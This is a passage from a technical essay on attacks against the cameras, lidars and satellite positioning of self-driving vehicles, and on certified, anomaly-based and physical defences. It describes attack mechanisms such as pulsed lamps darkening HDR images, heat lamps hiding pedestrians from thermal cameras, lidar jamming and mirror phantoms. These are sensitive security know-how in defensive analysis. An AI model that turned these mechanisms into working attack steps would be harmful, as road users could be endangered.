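can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of all values below it. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of all squared changes to colour values. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. Most noisy copies of the one could equally have come from the other, so the vote cannot shift much. The software can only estimate p from a sample, and the guarantee therefore holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

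With σ = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, three per pixel. If it turns from black to white, each value changes by 1, so the size of the change is √7,500, or about 87, which is about 135 times R. To cover the patch at the same p, σ would have to be about 68, and no classifier could recognise anything through noise 68 times as strong as the difference between black and white.

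R is too small to cover a change from 0 to 1 in even one colour value of one pixel. It covers only small changes spread over the whole picture. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, every colour value can shift by about 0.4 of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The proof is sound, but it does not cover the larger changes that a sticker would make.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers a set of attacks that fits stickers much better. The attacker may change the pixels inside one small patch in any way. The software masks the image in many positions, chosen so that at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same answer under every mask, the software accepts that answer, because at least one of those masks hid the patch.

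If one mask leads to a different answer from the rest, the software keeps that mask in place and tries a second one in each position. It accepts the different answer only if that answer stays the same under every second mask. A wrong answer would change, because one of the second masks hides the patch. This requires the classifier to be right about the clean image under every pair of masks, or 630 pairs for 36 positions. Developers can check this condition on test images, where they know the correct answer, but a vehicle on the road cannot check it for the sign ahead.

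On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of normal images correctly. For 62.1% of images, its proof guaranteed a correct answer against any square patch covering 2% of the picture. The protection depends on both fixed geometric rules, which ensure that some mask hides the patch, and a learned classifier. How often the proof applies depends on how well the classifier recognises partly covered images.

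The available proofs for detectors cover only patches that hide objects, not patches that make the vehicle brake for an object that does not exist. ObjectSeeker cuts the image along horizontal and vertical lines and blanks out one side at a time. Some of the cuts remove the patch and leave enough of the object for the detector to find, and the software merges the results. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* lists ObjectSeeker as a defence against patterns printed on T-shirts and cloaks and reports a score of 68.1% on Pascal VOC. DetectorGuard, described in the same survey, uses a separate model to estimate where objects are and checks whether the detector's boxes account for them all. It lowers normal performance by less than 1% on three datasets, including KITTI.

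Researchers have also certified models that fuse several sensors. MMCert, by Wang and colleagues (2024), makes many predictions, each from a small random sample of every sensor's data, and takes a vote. If the attacker has altered only a few pixels or points, most samples contain none of them.

The phantom car illustrates the limits of this idea. Suppose that a lidar frame holds 100,000 points and that each vote on whether the road ahead is clear or blocked uses a sample of 1,000. The chance that a sample contains none of the 60 false points is then about 55%. The proof has to assume that all the other samples vote "blocked", so "clear" is certain to win only if more than about 91% of the samples supported it before the attack. Smaller samples would strengthen the proof, but they would also contain fewer points from real obstacles. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, of which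 only about 20 would appear in each 1,000-point sample.

### What a chosen set leaves out, and what it covers

Each of these methods protects only against the set of changes it was built for. *SABER* (2025) tested this on BEVDet, a model that uses several cameras to locate objects around a vehicle. It replaced 10% of the model's training data with PGD examples, limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel, and continued training for two passes. An adversarial object designed against the undefended model and placed in the scene still substantially lowered the hardened model's detection scores. Two passes is light training, so a longer run might have resisted better. But an object in the scene changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, and the training does not reward a model for coping with changes that large.

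Developers can train a model against a larger set of attacks, since adversarial training works with patches as well as with faint noise. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* reports that Meta Adversarial Training, which trains against patches, scored 47% on a collection of traffic-light images. But a larger set makes the task harder, as the fall from 46.95% to 11.48% showed for noise alone. A model that has to withstand noise, patches and added lidar points at once has to sacrifice more performance elsewhere.

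Supporters of these defences can reply that a known set can include attacks nobody has invented yet. PatchCleanser's guarantee, for example, covers every pattern that anyone could print on a small patch. Physical limits also keep many practical attacks within sets that a defender can describe in advance. A sticker has to fit on the sign, and a laser can inject only a limited number of points. An attacker who wants a cheap and repeatable method will probably choose one of these attacks.

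This is a good reason to use such defences, and it supports premise 2 for attacks that a developer can describe. But a larger patch can fall outside the set of attacks that a defence covers. If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a patch covering 2% of it is a sticker about 11 centimetres square. A sticker about 17 centimetres square covers 5%, the same share as the 50 by 50 pixel patch in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, and costs hardly more to print. PatchCleanser can use larger masks against it, but each pair of masks then hides more of the sign, so the classifier will be right under every pair for fewer images. Attacks that fit none of the chosen sets, such as SABER's object, need a defence that does not depend on a description of the attack.

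## Detecting attacks that nobody has seen before

An anomaly detector doesn't need a description of the attack, so in principle it could catch SABER's object, a phantom car, or an attack nobody has invented yet. Premise 3 of the case for AI in every sensor depends on this working on real roads, where most anomalous inputs are harmless.

### Fitting, scoring and setting a threshold

Developers first record drives without attacks and fit a model to the data. They then need a score for how badly a new input x fits. With an autoencoder, the score is the reconstruction error,

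s(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

where r(x) is the network's rebuilt version of x. Other detectors estimate p(x), the probability density of normal data, and use s(x) = −log p(x), which is large for improbable inputs.

The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, developers can run the detector on normal data not used to fit it and choose a value that only a small share of the scores, such as 0.1%, exceed. This share is the false alarm rate, so developers can choose it in advance. They cannot do the same for the share of attacks that the detector will catch, because that depends on the scores of attacks they do not have.

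Those scores are not guaranteed to be high. An autoencoder may reconstruct a nearly black image well even if its training data contained none, because the image has little detail to get wrong. The simplest density model fits a separate bell curve to each pixel, so its most probable image is the average of all normal images, a grey blur that no working camera records.

### Tests on cameras and lidar

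*Cyberattack Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems* (2025) tested an anomaly detector, EfficientAD, on a colour camera and an event camera in the CARLA simulator. An event camera's pixels report changes in brightness as they happen instead of recording whole images. In EfficientAD, a "teacher" network turns an image into a set of features, and a "student" network learns to reproduce those features on normal images. The student should do badly on abnormal images, so the difference between the two networks' outputs is used as the anomaly score.

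The researchers trained the detector only on drives without attacks. They then turned 80% of the colour camera's pixels black or white at random, and flooded the event camera with false events amounting to about 60% of the frame size. They also tried filtering out the noise. These are the average scores:

| Camera | Normal | Attacked | Attacked, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
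| Event | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The study's abstract reports over 95% detection accuracy with fewer than 5% false positives. That is plausible for the colour camera but hard to reconcile with the event camera's scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.12 on normal data. If those scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that gives 5% false positives would be about 0.81, which is above the average score under attack. If the scores of attacked frames vary as much as those of normal frames, the detector would catch only about a third of the attacked frames. With the filter on, attacked data scored lower on average than normal data, so the detector would miss almost every attack.

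The colour camera's result is much clearer, but the attack was very crude. A rule that counts black and white pixels would catch it, and the study's filter already checks for such pixels. Every normal image scored 0.000000, which suggests that the simulated frames were far more alike than real ones, or that the software set low scores to zero. The researchers acknowledge that they did not fully explore adversarial examples, which an attacker might shape to look normal to the detector. Their most effective defence was a fixed rule that checked GPS positions against the inertial sensors.

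*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) used a network that estimates which parts of the surroundings a lidar can currently see, and ran it several times on the same data with random parts of the network switched off each time. The runs disagreed strongly under spoofing, even though the training data contained no attacks, so the disagreement could serve as an alarm. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that uncertainty estimates of this general kind become worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs as the training data grows. If so, the alarm might be less reliable in a manufacturer's system, which would have far more training data than a research prototype.

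### Holding attacks out of the test

Researchers can accidentally fit a detector to known attacks even when its training data contain none. In the CARLA study, the researchers chose EfficientAD after comparing several models for their purpose. If that comparison used the same attacks as the final test, the result partly reflects choosing a model that suited those attacks.

A stricter test withholds the attacks until the final evaluation. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) counts an attack as unseen only if it was not used in training, model selection or threshold setting. The paper trains an autoencoder on the normal order of messages in a vehicle's internal network, in windows of 100 messages, and sets the detection threshold using separate normal data. But this detector monitors messages between control units, and the test covers only attacks that change the order of message types. Comparable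 tests on camera or lidar data are hard to find.

Studies of satellite positioning may test only a few kinds of attack. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) and *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) both simulate false turns, false stops and overshoots. The later study tested two models that compared the reported position with camera images and motion data. Both caught all 20 stop attacks, and of the 60 overshoots, one caught 53 and the other 56. These results are good, but they are weak evidence that the models would catch other kinds of attack. The earlier study set its threshold at the largest error observed between GPS and the vehicle's other sensors. This avoids alarms over ordinary inaccuracy, but it would also miss a false position within that margin.

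A known attack that was left out of training is still easier to detect than a new one, because researchers usually know about it when they design the detector. The strongest test would be to freeze a detector and then run it on attacks published later.

### Fog, low sun and roads in another country

An anomaly detector measures whether data are unusual, not whether somebody has tampered with them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs, such as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night or when there is more fog than its designers planned for. Low sun has a similar effect. A semantic shift introduces something new, such as a type of vehicle that did not exist when the developers collected their data. Neither of these shifts involves an attack.

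*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) measured how detectors respond to such shifts. In one test, the researchers treated Cityscapes street scenes as normal and compared them with road scenes from India. They report the AUROC, the probability (in per cent) that a randomly chosen Indian scene gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

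Two simple detectors scored 99.8. One fitted a sum of bell curves to the normal data, and the other measured the distance to the nearest normal examples. A third, U3HS, scored 9.5, so it usually rated the Indian scenes as more normal than the Cityscapes ones. Although it missed the change of country, U3HS did find new objects such as a bear or a frisbee in other images.

A detector that scores 99.8 is useful for warning that a perception model trained only on Cityscapes may be unreliable in India, but as an attack alarm it would go off on nearly every Indian street. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly cites comparisons that rank detectors by how well they recognise covariate shift, but a manufacturer that wanted an attack alarm might reasonably prefer a detector near the bottom of that ranking.

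Developers can add fog and Indian roads to the normal data, which should reduce these false alarms. But the detector then accepts a wider range of inputs, which may include an attack. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that developers deliberately build perception models to ignore mild covariate shifts, so the models' outputs are a poor way to detect them. There is also no obvious point at which a detector should start rejecting inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless image damage to damage that makes the task impossible, with no universal boundary between them.

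### How many alarms are real

Even a small false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a sensor takes several frames a second. A camera that takes 10 frames a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% gives 36 false alarms an hour. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 23 cameras, lidars and radars. If each had a detector with the same false alarm rate, also checking 10 frames a second, the vehicle would have 828 false alarms an hour, or about one every four seconds. At 5%, the limit claimed in the CARLA study, the detector on a single camera could raise 1,800 an hour.

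Almost none of these alarms would be real. Suppose that attackers alter one frame in a million and that the detector catches 99% of the altered frames. The probability that an alarm is real is then

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. One frame in a million is an average of one every 28 hours of driving, which is probably far more than most vehicles would ever meet. Catching all attacks instead of 99% would change the result very little. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

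Proving such a low rate takes a lot of driving. *Deep Defence on Wheels* used 150 blocks of normal data per vehicle to set its threshold. If none of 150 independent blocks raises a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million independent blocks without a false alarm.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.001³, or one in a billion, which would happen about once every 28,000 hours. The detector would still catch 97% of attacks lasting three frames, only 0.2 seconds after the first alarm.

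But errors in consecutive frames are correlated. Low sun that causes a false alarm in one frame is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose that after each false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of being another. The 36 false alarms an hour then come in 3.6 runs, averaging ten frames each, and most runs last long enough to satisfy a three-frame rule.

| Alarms in a row required | Added delay | False alarms an hour if errors are independent | False alarms an hour if errors persist |
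|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 36 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.00004 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 s | practically none | 1.4 |
| 79 | 7.8 s | practically none | 0.001 |

The 90% is an assumption, and engineers would have to measure the real figure on the road, but it shows how misleading a calculation that assumes independence can be. A wait of nearly eight seconds would also be far too long. *RACF* (2026) tested an adversarial patch that hid a stop sign from a small indoor test car. The attack succeeded in 50% of trials when the patch appeared for half a second, 90% at one second and 100% at three. Waiting for consecutive alarms also helps an attacker whose effect comes and goes, because one normal frame restarts the count. A rule such as "three alarms in the last ten frames" avoids this, but lets more false alarms through.

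The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds. Recording the event is almost harmless, but braking on a motorway 36 times an hour would be unacceptable.

### Three attacks from 2026

Nobody appears to have run a pre-2026 anomaly detector on the three attacks below, so we can only infer what one would have found, based on how each attack works.

**Pulsed light.** Many cameras use high-dynamic-range (HDR) imaging, which merges several pictures taken with different exposure times to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. HDR relies on steady lighting. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that aims a pulsing lamp at the camera so that the exposures receive different amounts of light. The merged image can then come out darker even though the lamp adds light. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80% darker than under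 a steady lamp of matching brightness.

Other cameras produced brighter images or glare. In a test with a parked car and a camera running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, the area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's display no longer showed that the path was blocked. But the lamp was only three metres away, and in simulated daylight the attack changed the image by less than about 8%.

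A detector trained earlier would probably have flagged the iPhone's video, because a scene that repeatedly goes dark and recovers is unusual. Detection seems less likely for the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera. Its typical image brightness in the dim room was 11.2 without a lamp, 9.0 under attack and 68.2 under steady light. A detector that judged single frames would probably have scored the attacked image as an ordinary night scene. The camera's own software also responded as if it were night, switching on its spotlight or infrared mode in all ten trials.

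An attack's clearest trace is disagreement between exposures, which merging removes. Domeke and colleagues checked the exposures before merging, using a fixed rule that discards any exposure whose brightness differs too much from its reference. In simulated night scenes, the rule caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases without rejecting a clean one. This supports premise 4's claim that the sensor holds the best evidence, but using that evidence did not require a learned model. They corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and they warn that abrupt but harmless changes in lighting may also trigger the rule. If the clean test also had 756 cases, the actual false alarm rate could still be 0.4%, or 143 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second.

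Thermal cameras record infrared radiation and help vehicles find people in darkness and fog. *The Heat is On*, presented by Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues in February 2026, describes using a small heat lamp to exploit three steps by which these cameras form an image. One step is contrast adjustment, which can reduce to plain scaling between the coldest and hottest points when temperatures in a scene vary widely. A very hot object then takes up most of the scale, and a pedestrian fades into the background. On an established set of driving images, this cut the mean average precision for pedestrians by up to 50%.

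Another weakness is calibration, which the camera repeats every few minutes. If a hot object is in view during calibration, the correction leaves a false shape in the image that remains after the object has gone, until the next calibration. The last weakness is reflection inside the lens, which produces a copy of a hot object on the opposite side of the image. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the attacks made the perception model miss up to 100% of pedestrians and created false obstacles in up to 91% of attempts.

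A detector with access to the raw data might have noticed an extremely hot spot, but low contrast alone would be a poor signal, because at a typical camera setting between 19% and 61% of scenes in three public collections already met the condition that the attack exploits. A false shape that resembles a pedestrian is even harder for an anomaly detector to catch, because pedestrians are part of its normal data. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, likewise concludes that defences against heat patterns in the scene must cope with plausible silhouettes. However, the false shape stays at the same pixels while the scene moves, so a detector that compared several frames might have caught it.

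Sunlight and exhaust pipes can cause similar effects without an attacker, and Bhupathiraju and colleagues write that telling natural effects from malicious ones "remains challenging". They instead used signal-processing rules that work without determining whether there is an attack. One rule excludes extreme heat peaks from the contrast adjustment, which reduced the loss of precision from 50% to 4%. On 565 images with only natural heat sources, the adjusted pictures stayed very similar to the originals. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research group, explains in the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026) that the data are already altered when the vehicle receives them, so the repair belongs inside the camera.

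**Stripes.** A stereo camera, which *Illusion of Depth* deceived with repeating patterns, calculates the distance Z to a detail from its shift d between the two images:

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the two lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a shift of 30 pixels. If it carries stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a shift of 40 or 20 pixels matches equally well, and the camera may report 7.5 or 15 metres.

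The idea was partly known before 2026. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that regular gaps between repeated textures made patches more effective against stereo systems, including a commercial depth camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) tested block patterns on a ground vehicle. A developer who followed this research could have included such patterns in training, so a fair test of novelty would need a detector older than both studies.

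Such a detector would have found little unusual in either camera image, because both accurately show a striped surface, and normal roads have plenty of striped objects such as railings, shutters and crossings. The calculated depth is more promising, because part of a car's flat rear should not be several metres nearer than the rest. But a real fence can cause the same error, so an alarm that correctly flagged the error would not show that an attack had caused it. The illusion that triggered emergency braking lasted half a second, which at 10 frames a second leaves only five frames in which to raise the alarm.

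*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes another way to make a stereo camera misjudge depth. A scratch on one lens produced a streak of light, and the camera reported a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was 21 metres away. The streak appears in only one of the two images, so a detector comparing them might have found it. But ordinary wear can also scratch a lens, so a streak would not prove an attack.

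The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that Rampazzi's team corrected the cause of the stripe illusion instead of training models on more examples. The team added a step to conventional depth software that recognises repeated patterns and prevents wrong matches, and it changed how neural networks respond to such patterns. This approach also helps with real fences, where an alarm would only have been a nuisance. However, the team had to discover the weakness before it could write the corrections. An anomaly detector could already have been in the vehicle, which is the best reason to install one, even if it catches only some new attacks.

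## What a single sensor can tell from its own data

The main support for premise 4, that a learned model belongs in the sensor, is that a sensor has evidence it never passes on. A fixed rule was enough to use that evidence in the pulsed-lamp attack, but a learned model has done much better than a simple rule against lidar jamming.

A lidar records how the strength of the returning light changes after each pulse. It takes the strongest peak in this waveform as the echo and discards the rest to save bandwidth and time. During jamming, the strongest peak usually belongs to the attacker, but the real echo is still there, only weaker. Modern lidars fire several lasers at once, and Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) use this to separate the two in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so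 all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same moment. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser hits something different. Their network, PULSAR-Net, finds and deletes the false pulses, and the strongest remaining peak becomes the echo.

A fixed rule can use the same fact by averaging the simultaneous waveforms and subtracting the average from each one. Yoshida and colleagues tested this against simulated jamming on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. One perception model had a mean average precision of 69.9 without an attack. Under attack, it scored 1.9 with the rule and 64.0 with PULSAR-Net. The rule left some false pulses in place and weakened real echoes. The gap was smaller on KITTI, where another model scored 41.1 with the rule and 56.1 with PULSAR-Net. A better-designed rule might narrow it further.

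The team then jammed a real lidar, built with a major supplier to output its waveforms. Although PULSAR-Net was trained only on simulated jamming, it recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased in static scenes and 73% in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h. Three existing perception models used the repaired point clouds without any changes, so containing an attack at the sensor benefits everything downstream.

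### What a sensor can run

In many vehicles, a model that needs raw data has to run inside the sensor because the data never leave it. *Radar Data Integrity Verification Using 2D QIM-Based Data Hiding* (Changalvala, Fedoruk and Malik, 2020) notes that most sensors for automated driving are sold as "smart" units, which detect and track objects internally and output only a list of them. Many of these sensors use a vehicle network whose messages carry just 8 bytes of data each, whereas a lidar scan of the size that PULSAR-Net processes has about 46 million values (57,600 directions with 800 time steps each).

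PULSAR-Net handles 31.7 such scans a second, more than the 10 to 20 at which perception systems usually work, but it does so on an RTX 5090, a graphics card rated at 575 watts. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip whose receiving circuits use 3.1 milliwatts per channel, or about 50 milliwatts for all 16. The two do different jobs, but the comparison shows roughly how far a network of this size is from fitting into a sensor. Yoshida and colleagues suggest running PULSAR-Net only when a lighter detector detects jamming. That would save energy, but the vehicle would still have to carry the hardware.

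Xiao and colleagues also say that software defences in general strain the limited computing power and energy of embedded systems. A maker could shrink the network or build a special chip for it, but a special chip would lose some of the flexibility described in premise 5, because updates could change the model only within what the chip can run.

Updates are also harder to manage when the models are spread over many sensors. The Waymo vehicle's 23 cameras, lidars and radars would need 23 secure update channels, each a possible way in for malware. Malicious code inside a lidar, the kind that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* examines, would also defeat containment at the source, which depends on the source being clean.

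### The limit on any detector

More computing power cannot help a detector if attacked and normal data are too much alike. Let P be the probability distribution of normal data and Q that of attacked data. Any detector, learned or fixed, amounts to a set A of inputs that raise an alarm. Its detection rate is Q(A), the probability that attacked data fall in this set, and its false alarm rate is P(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is

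TV(P, Q) = max_A |Q(A) − P(A)|

which is the largest difference in probability for any set of inputs whatever. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Since the detector's own set is one of those over which the maximum runs,

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q).

If the distance is 0.05 and the developers allow a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector can catch at most 5.1% of attacks. More training data or a larger network may bring the detector closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit. An adaptive attacker will also choose signals that keep the distance small, within the range the equipment can produce.

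Watching for longer can help a detector. If successive frames are independent, the distance over n frames is at most 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 0.40 for ten frames. But frames a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, and if the distance for a single frame is zero, it stays zero over any number of independent frames.

The bound also supports premise 4 mathematically. Processing can reduce the distance between two distributions but never increase it, so the best possible detector using the waveforms is at least as good as the best possible detector using only the point cloud. The same reasoning favours giving a detector data from other sensors, which sensor-level AI by definition does not have.

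In the phantom car attack, a single false echo may be indistinguishable from a real one. A lidar computes distance as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. Light that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the pulse therefore registers as an object 30 metres away, whoever sent it. If the attacker also matches the brightness and length of a real echo, real and false echoes have the same distribution, and a detector that examines one echo at a time will flag both equally often. A whole scan contains more information, such as whether other beams pass through the supposed car. If that isn't enough, the defender has to change the sensor so that its real signal is harder to copy.

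### Signals that are hard to copy

Random timing makes a lidar harder to fool with false echoes. Older lidars fire in a fixed rhythm. The one that Cao and colleagues attacked fires every 2.304 microseconds, so their equipment could detect one pulse and time its false echoes to match the following ones. An attacker has to predict pulses this way to create a phantom nearer than the attacking equipment, because a reply to the same pulse cannot arrive before a reflection from the equipment would. If the lidar shifts each pulse at random by up to 200 nanoseconds, the false echoes scatter over 30 metres and no longer form a car.

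*Navigating Threats* reports that such features hinder injected patterns but not the removal of real objects, based on tests that Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues published in 2024. Nagata and colleagues call random timing an effective defence against injected points and accept that their own attack may achieve little against newer lidars.

The removal attack floods the lidar with rapid pulses, and it worked on most of the newer models tested, according to Nonaka and colleagues. A lidar with a range of 150 metres detects echoes for one microsecond after each pulse, so a laser firing a million times a second puts a false pulse into practically every detection period, no matter when the lidar fires.

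**Coded pulses.** Some commercial lidars fire pulses in pairs and vary the interval between them, for instance between 300 and 480 nanoseconds. The receiver accepts only pairs with the expected interval. Flooding can defeat this too, since two of the many false pulses may happen to have the right spacing. If each false pair has a 5% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of 20 independent pairs matches is 64%. A 2025 study by Sato and colleagues demonstrated an attack that gets past such timing codes.

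Nonaka and colleagues therefore also vary the relative strength of the two pulses. Their receiver accepts a pair only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where Δt and r are the interval and strength ratio that the lidar sent, Δt′ and r′ are the measured values, and τ and ε are the permitted errors. A distant pedestrian reflects both pulses equally weakly, so the ratio survives the journey. If the ratio also had a 5% chance of matching by luck, the 64% in the example above would fall to about 5%.

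In the team's experiment, flooding made a pedestrian 40 metres away disappear from the lidar's data. Every measurement failed without the code, while 73% succeeded with it. The team applied the strength check afterwards to data from two separate scans, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. They tested indoors, with one kind of attack. The code also does not protect against an attacker who captures the lidar's own pulses and sends them back, because these have the right interval and ratio.

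**Challenge and response.** Shoukry and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2015, called PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication). A sensor that emits a signal switches its transmitter off at random moments. If the receiver still picks up a signal, it must come from another source. An attacker needs a little time to notice that the transmitter is off and stop transmitting, and the sensor can detect the attack during that delay. In 2016, Shin and colleagues showed that an attacker can stop before the sensor's next reading by sampling the signal faster than the sensor does. The defender then has to sample faster too, which makes the sensor more expensive. On a busy road, a signal received while the transmitter is off could also come from another vehicle's lidar.

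**Signed satellite messages.** Europe's Galileo satellites broadcast authentication data called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). A satellite sends its navigation message, which includes its orbit and clock data, with a short code computed using a secret key. It releases the key about 30 seconds later, too late for a forger to use, and the receiver then checks the code. An attacker therefore cannot easily invent a satellite message. However, the receiver computes its position from arrival times, which the code does not cover. An attacker who records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it 100 nanoseconds late can make the satellite appear 30 metres further away, and the message will still pass the check.

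**Watermarks.** Changalvala and colleagues protect the object list that a radar sends to the vehicle's central computer. They shift each object's coordinates slightly onto one of several interleaved grids, and the choice of grid encodes hidden bits. With two grids, for example, a coordinate at a whole multiple of 4 centimetres could stand for 0, and one halfway between two multiples could stand for 1. The central computer checks for the expected bits to detect whether someone has altered the list on the way. The watermark adds no length to the messages, whereas a conventional authentication code can take up to 8 bytes, as much as an entire message on many vehicle networks.

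The watermark does not help against a false echo. Changalvala and colleagues assume the radar's input is authentic, so a phantom gets a valid watermark like any other object. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe this as a general weakness of encryption and authentication, because attackers can bypass both by deceiving the sensor before either is applied. They add that physical sensors offer few opportunities for authentication at that point.

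Sensors that emit no signal cannot add a code to what they measure, but their hardware can still make an attack harder. Xiao and colleagues suggest building several moving parts with different resonant frequencies into one accelerometer, so that a tone that shakes one leaves at least one other undisturbed. None of these ways to separate real signals from false ones needs a learned model.

### Learned and fixed checks on one lidar

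Many lidars already on the road have no pulse codes, and even a coded lidar can be deceived by a copy of its own pulses. Researchers have therefore designed fixed checks for the finished point cloud. CARLO checks for beams that pass through a supposedly solid car. Shadow-Catcher, from 2021, checks the area behind the object, where a real car would block the laser and leave no points. ADoPT, from 2023, tracks groups of points from frame to frame and flags those that do not move consistently.

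Roadside mirrors defeat all three checks. A mirror sends the lidar's beam to a real object and back, and the lidar places the object behind the mirror, at the full length of the path. The phantom has the shape of a real car because it is an image of one, and it moves smoothly as the vehicle approaches. The pulses are the lidar's own, so pulse codes do not help. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) applied the three checks to 191 mirror phantoms from real drives. The CARLO and ADoPT checks flagged none of them when the box fitted the phantom tightly. At one setting, the Shadow-Catcher check flagged 68.1% of the phantoms, but also all the simulated real cars at similar distances. *MirrorGuard* rebuilt the checks from their published descriptions, partly in simplified form, and they were designed to catch injected points. Even with these limits, the result is a strong reason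 not to rely on one physical trace.

Yahia and colleagues, who first demonstrated the mirror attack, proposed a neural network that would examine the brightness and length of each echo to recognise reflections that are "too perfect". They named the lack of labelled data and the computing load as the main obstacles. Expecting a bright reflection can also mislead, because the phantom is dim. The light loses energy at the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light, only ρ² remains. On the real recordings, a simple test for unusually bright points had an AUROC of 13.2, far worse than guessing, while a test for dark ones reached 87.5.

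MirrorGuard, a filter by Bouferroum and colleagues, uses the phantom's darkness and two geometric facts. Every beam that reaches the phantom must cross the mirror's surface, and an opaque mirror hides whatever is really behind it. The filter looks for large flat surfaces, tracks dark groups of points that appear behind them over several scans, and deletes the groups that meet all its conditions. It works on one lidar's data before any perception model receives them. On nine real recordings, it removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and only 483 of 22.9 million other points.

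By the detection bound, these rates imply a distance of at least 0.96 between phantom and other points on these recordings, if a detector considers the points' surroundings. A learned model could use this difference too. The team compared MirrorGuard with five existing models. Each of the five was trained on seven of the recordings, had its threshold set on an eighth, and was tested on the ninth. Recall is the share of the phantom's points that a method removed, and precision is the share of removed points that belonged to a phantom. The table also shows results when the training data contained no mirror at the tilt used in the test.

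| Method | Recall | Precision | Recall at a new tilt | Precision at a new tilt | Processor time per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorGuard (fixed) | 96.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% | 99.0% | 59 ms |
| LMNet | 98.4% | 97.2% | 50.0% | 97.9% | 523 ms |
| SalsaNext | 88.8% | 99.2% | 60.9% | 91.1% | 287 ms |
| WeatherNet | 70.2% | 62.5% | 23.9% | 43.5% | 664 ms |
| LightGBM | 55.8% | 34.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% | 196 ms |
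| PointNet | 47.8% | 43.8% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 618 ms |

LMNet matched the physics-based filter when the test resembled its training data, but it missed half of the phantom's points when the mirror was at a new angle. Training on simulated drives worked even worse. All five models trained this way found at least 96.6% of the phantom points in new simulations, but on the real recordings, at most 2.9% of the points they removed belonged to a phantom.

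The comparison is somewhat unfair to the learned models. Their designers built them for other tasks, such as removing rain from point clouds, and nine recordings from one site are very little training data. MirrorGuard's designers knew the attack and set some of the filter's 55 design values to suit it. They also knew the laws of reflection, which hold at every angle, so the filter did not need an example from each one.

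MirrorGuard was also the only method to process each scan within the lidar's 100-millisecond limit on an ordinary processor, although SalsaNext and WeatherNet did so easily on a graphics card. Even MirrorGuard used 4.5 joules per scan on a server processor, or 45 watts at ten scans a second. Dedicated hardware would probably need less, but the version tested uses too much power to run inside the lidar and should run on a separate processor beside it.

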